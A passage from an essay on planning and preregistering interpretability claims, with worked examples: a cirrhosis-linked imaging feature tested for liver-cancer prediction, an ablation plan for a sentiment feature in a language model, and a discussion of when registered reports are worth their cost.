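Suppose the team finds its 185 cases and the odds ratio is 1.65. The formula gives an interval of 1.43 to 1.91, so the data support the claim. When the team adjusts for known cirrhosis, the ratio falls to 1.05 (0.88 to 1.26). R85 has passed its test but is of little use, because it mostly repeats what the hospital already knew. The team could report that the feature reproduces, but not that it is a new marker. If the adjusted ratio had been 1.50 (1.25 to 1.80), R85 would have added something to the diagnosis, perhaps because it reflects how severe the cirrhosis is or identifies patients whose cirrhosis nobody had coded. The team would need another study to find out which.

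In a second scenario, 185 cases give an odds ratio of 1.10, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.27. The claim fails, though this wouldn't mean that cirrhosis is harmless. If recorded cirrhosis still predicts liver cancer in the same patients, the records are good enough to show the association, and the most likely cause of the failure is the detector, which may not work well on the way this hospital's radiologists write. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the diagnoses or the follow-up, and the plan voids the test.

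The team might also run out of hospitals after 45 cases. An odds ratio of 1.65 would then have an interval from 1.23 to 2.21. R85 would predict liver cancer, but the true ratio might be too small to matter. Without a registered threshold, the team could easily present this as a full success, since the estimate is the same as in the first scenario and the p-value is below 0.001.

### A shorter plan for an intervention

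An intervention on a language model needs a shorter plan, mainly because reviews are easier to get than patients. Suppose the researcher with the "disappointment" feature has found in exploratory runs that removing it lowers the model's preference for "negative" over "positive" by 0.3, measured as a difference in log probabilities. The effect varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher considers a change below 0.2, which lowers the odds of "negative" by about 18%, too small to matter. The test then needs

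n ≈ 10.5 × 1² / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 1,050 reviews

These must be reviews in which the feature is active, because removing an inactive feature does nothing. If it is active in one review out of 20, the researcher has to collect about 21,000. The rest of the plan could fit on a page:

- **Edit:** Set the feature to zero at every position except the first, and keep the part of the activity that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct.
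- **Data:** Take the first 1,050 reviews with an active feature, in random order, from those published after a given date.
- **Measure:** Record the average change in log p("negative") − log p("positive"). A change that merely makes the model less sure of every word should largely cancel out.
- **Controls:** Repeat the test with three features that fire about as often and as strongly but have other labels, and with a random direction scaled to make edits of the same size.
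- **Rival explanation:** Repeat it on the reviews that don't contain "boring" or "dull".
- **Side effects:** Apply the same edit to 1,000 passages on other subjects, where it may raise the model's prediction error by no more than 1%.
- **Void if:** A push along the model's own gradient fails to move the preference in the expected direction.
- **Rule:** The claim passes if the whole 95% interval shows a fall of more than 0.2, the fall is significantly larger than for every control, the rival test also shows a fall, and the side effects stay within their limit.

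If the feature passes, the researcher can say that removing it in this way changes this model's verdict on reviews of this kind. If it fails, the model may still use the feature but have a second route to the same verdict, so that removing one makes no difference. In the Pythia experiment, 45% of the features passed the removal test, 65% passed a test that switched them on where they were normally inactive, and 70% passed at least one of the two. A researcher who plans to run both tests should say so, and either require the feature to pass both or set a stricter threshold for each, because the second test otherwise gives the feature another chance to pass.

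### A registered report for interpretability

*Taming the Beast* proposes registered reports for applied machine learning to limit researchers' freedom to adjust their analyses. An interpretability version could closely follow the format used in psychology, but Stage 1 reviewers could check more because the feature already exists and they can run it. Reviewers in psychology can only read about a planned experiment.

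Reviewers could load the frozen files and confirm that R85 gives the stated values on a few sample reports. They could also run the analysis code on invented data, once with a true odds ratio of 1.65 and once with a ratio of 1, to check that it finds an effect only in the first set. They could try the baselines, look for an obvious one the team left out, and check that the verbs in the claim match the test. The team should also submit its record of the search, including abandoned labels and layers. Reviewers don't need this record to judge the test on locked data, but it helps them judge whether the claim is plausible enough to be worth a hospital's time.

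Independent analysts are most useful while the plan can still change. The editor could give two of them the claim and a description of the data, but not the team's method, and ask how they would test the claim. If they propose to estimate different quantities, the claim is still too vague. If they agree on the quantity but choose different controls or follow-up, their choices go into the list of alternative analyses. This check would have helped research on circuits, where most pairs of published analysis choices led to different descriptions of the same model. Another analyst could write a second version of the main program from the text of the plan, as Li and Sreedhar did.

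The journal would then accept the article in principle, and the custodian would run the test. At Stage 2, reviewers would check the void conditions, then the deviations, and only then the result.

Months of review would be a serious burden in a field where new models appear every few weeks, but much of the delay is avoidable. The team can publish its exploratory paper at once, with the claim marked as a hypothesis, so that other groups can use the idea and only the confirmed version has to wait. Reviewers of a single late claim assess one test rather than a whole project, so a journal could reasonably ask for their reports in two weeks and allow one round of revision. The NeurIPS workshop's one week seems too short for reviewers who are expected to run code. In medical studies, the review can overlap with the hospital's approval process, although an ethics committee may then ask for changes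 that the reviewers have to see.

A newer model may make the result less interesting but not invalid. The files of an open model stay the same however long the review takes. A company can withdraw a hosted model before the study ends, so a team that studies one should secure access until the test is over or choose an open model.

### When the format costs too much

A registered report would be excessive for the "disappointment" feature because the test takes an afternoon, anyone with the files can repeat it on fresh reviews, and a wrong answer harms nobody. A one-page public plan with a trustworthy date gives most of the benefit. If a researcher only wants others to look at a feature, labeling it "exploratory" is enough.

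The format also makes little sense when researchers can't answer the question with the data they have. A hospital with six cases of liver cancer should not spend months having a plan reviewed for a test that will almost certainly be inconclusive. It would do better to join a group of hospitals or publish its estimate with a suitably wide interval.

The stronger candidates for registration are claims that people will act on but few others could check, because the data are private or the experiment is expensive. R85 is not one of them, because doctors already know that cirrhosis leads to liver cancer.

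A better choice from the same study would be I76, an image feature that predicted later sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Radiologists found that it responds to badly swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. The written reports don't consistently mention this, so a word search could not replace the feature. Sepsis is also common enough to study. The community hospital in the original study had 623 case scans and Mayo had 228, so a single new hospital might well reach 185 cases. The baseline would be the hard part, because patients with swollen bowels are often very ill already, and the team would have to show that I76 predicts more than a doctor's record of how ill they were.
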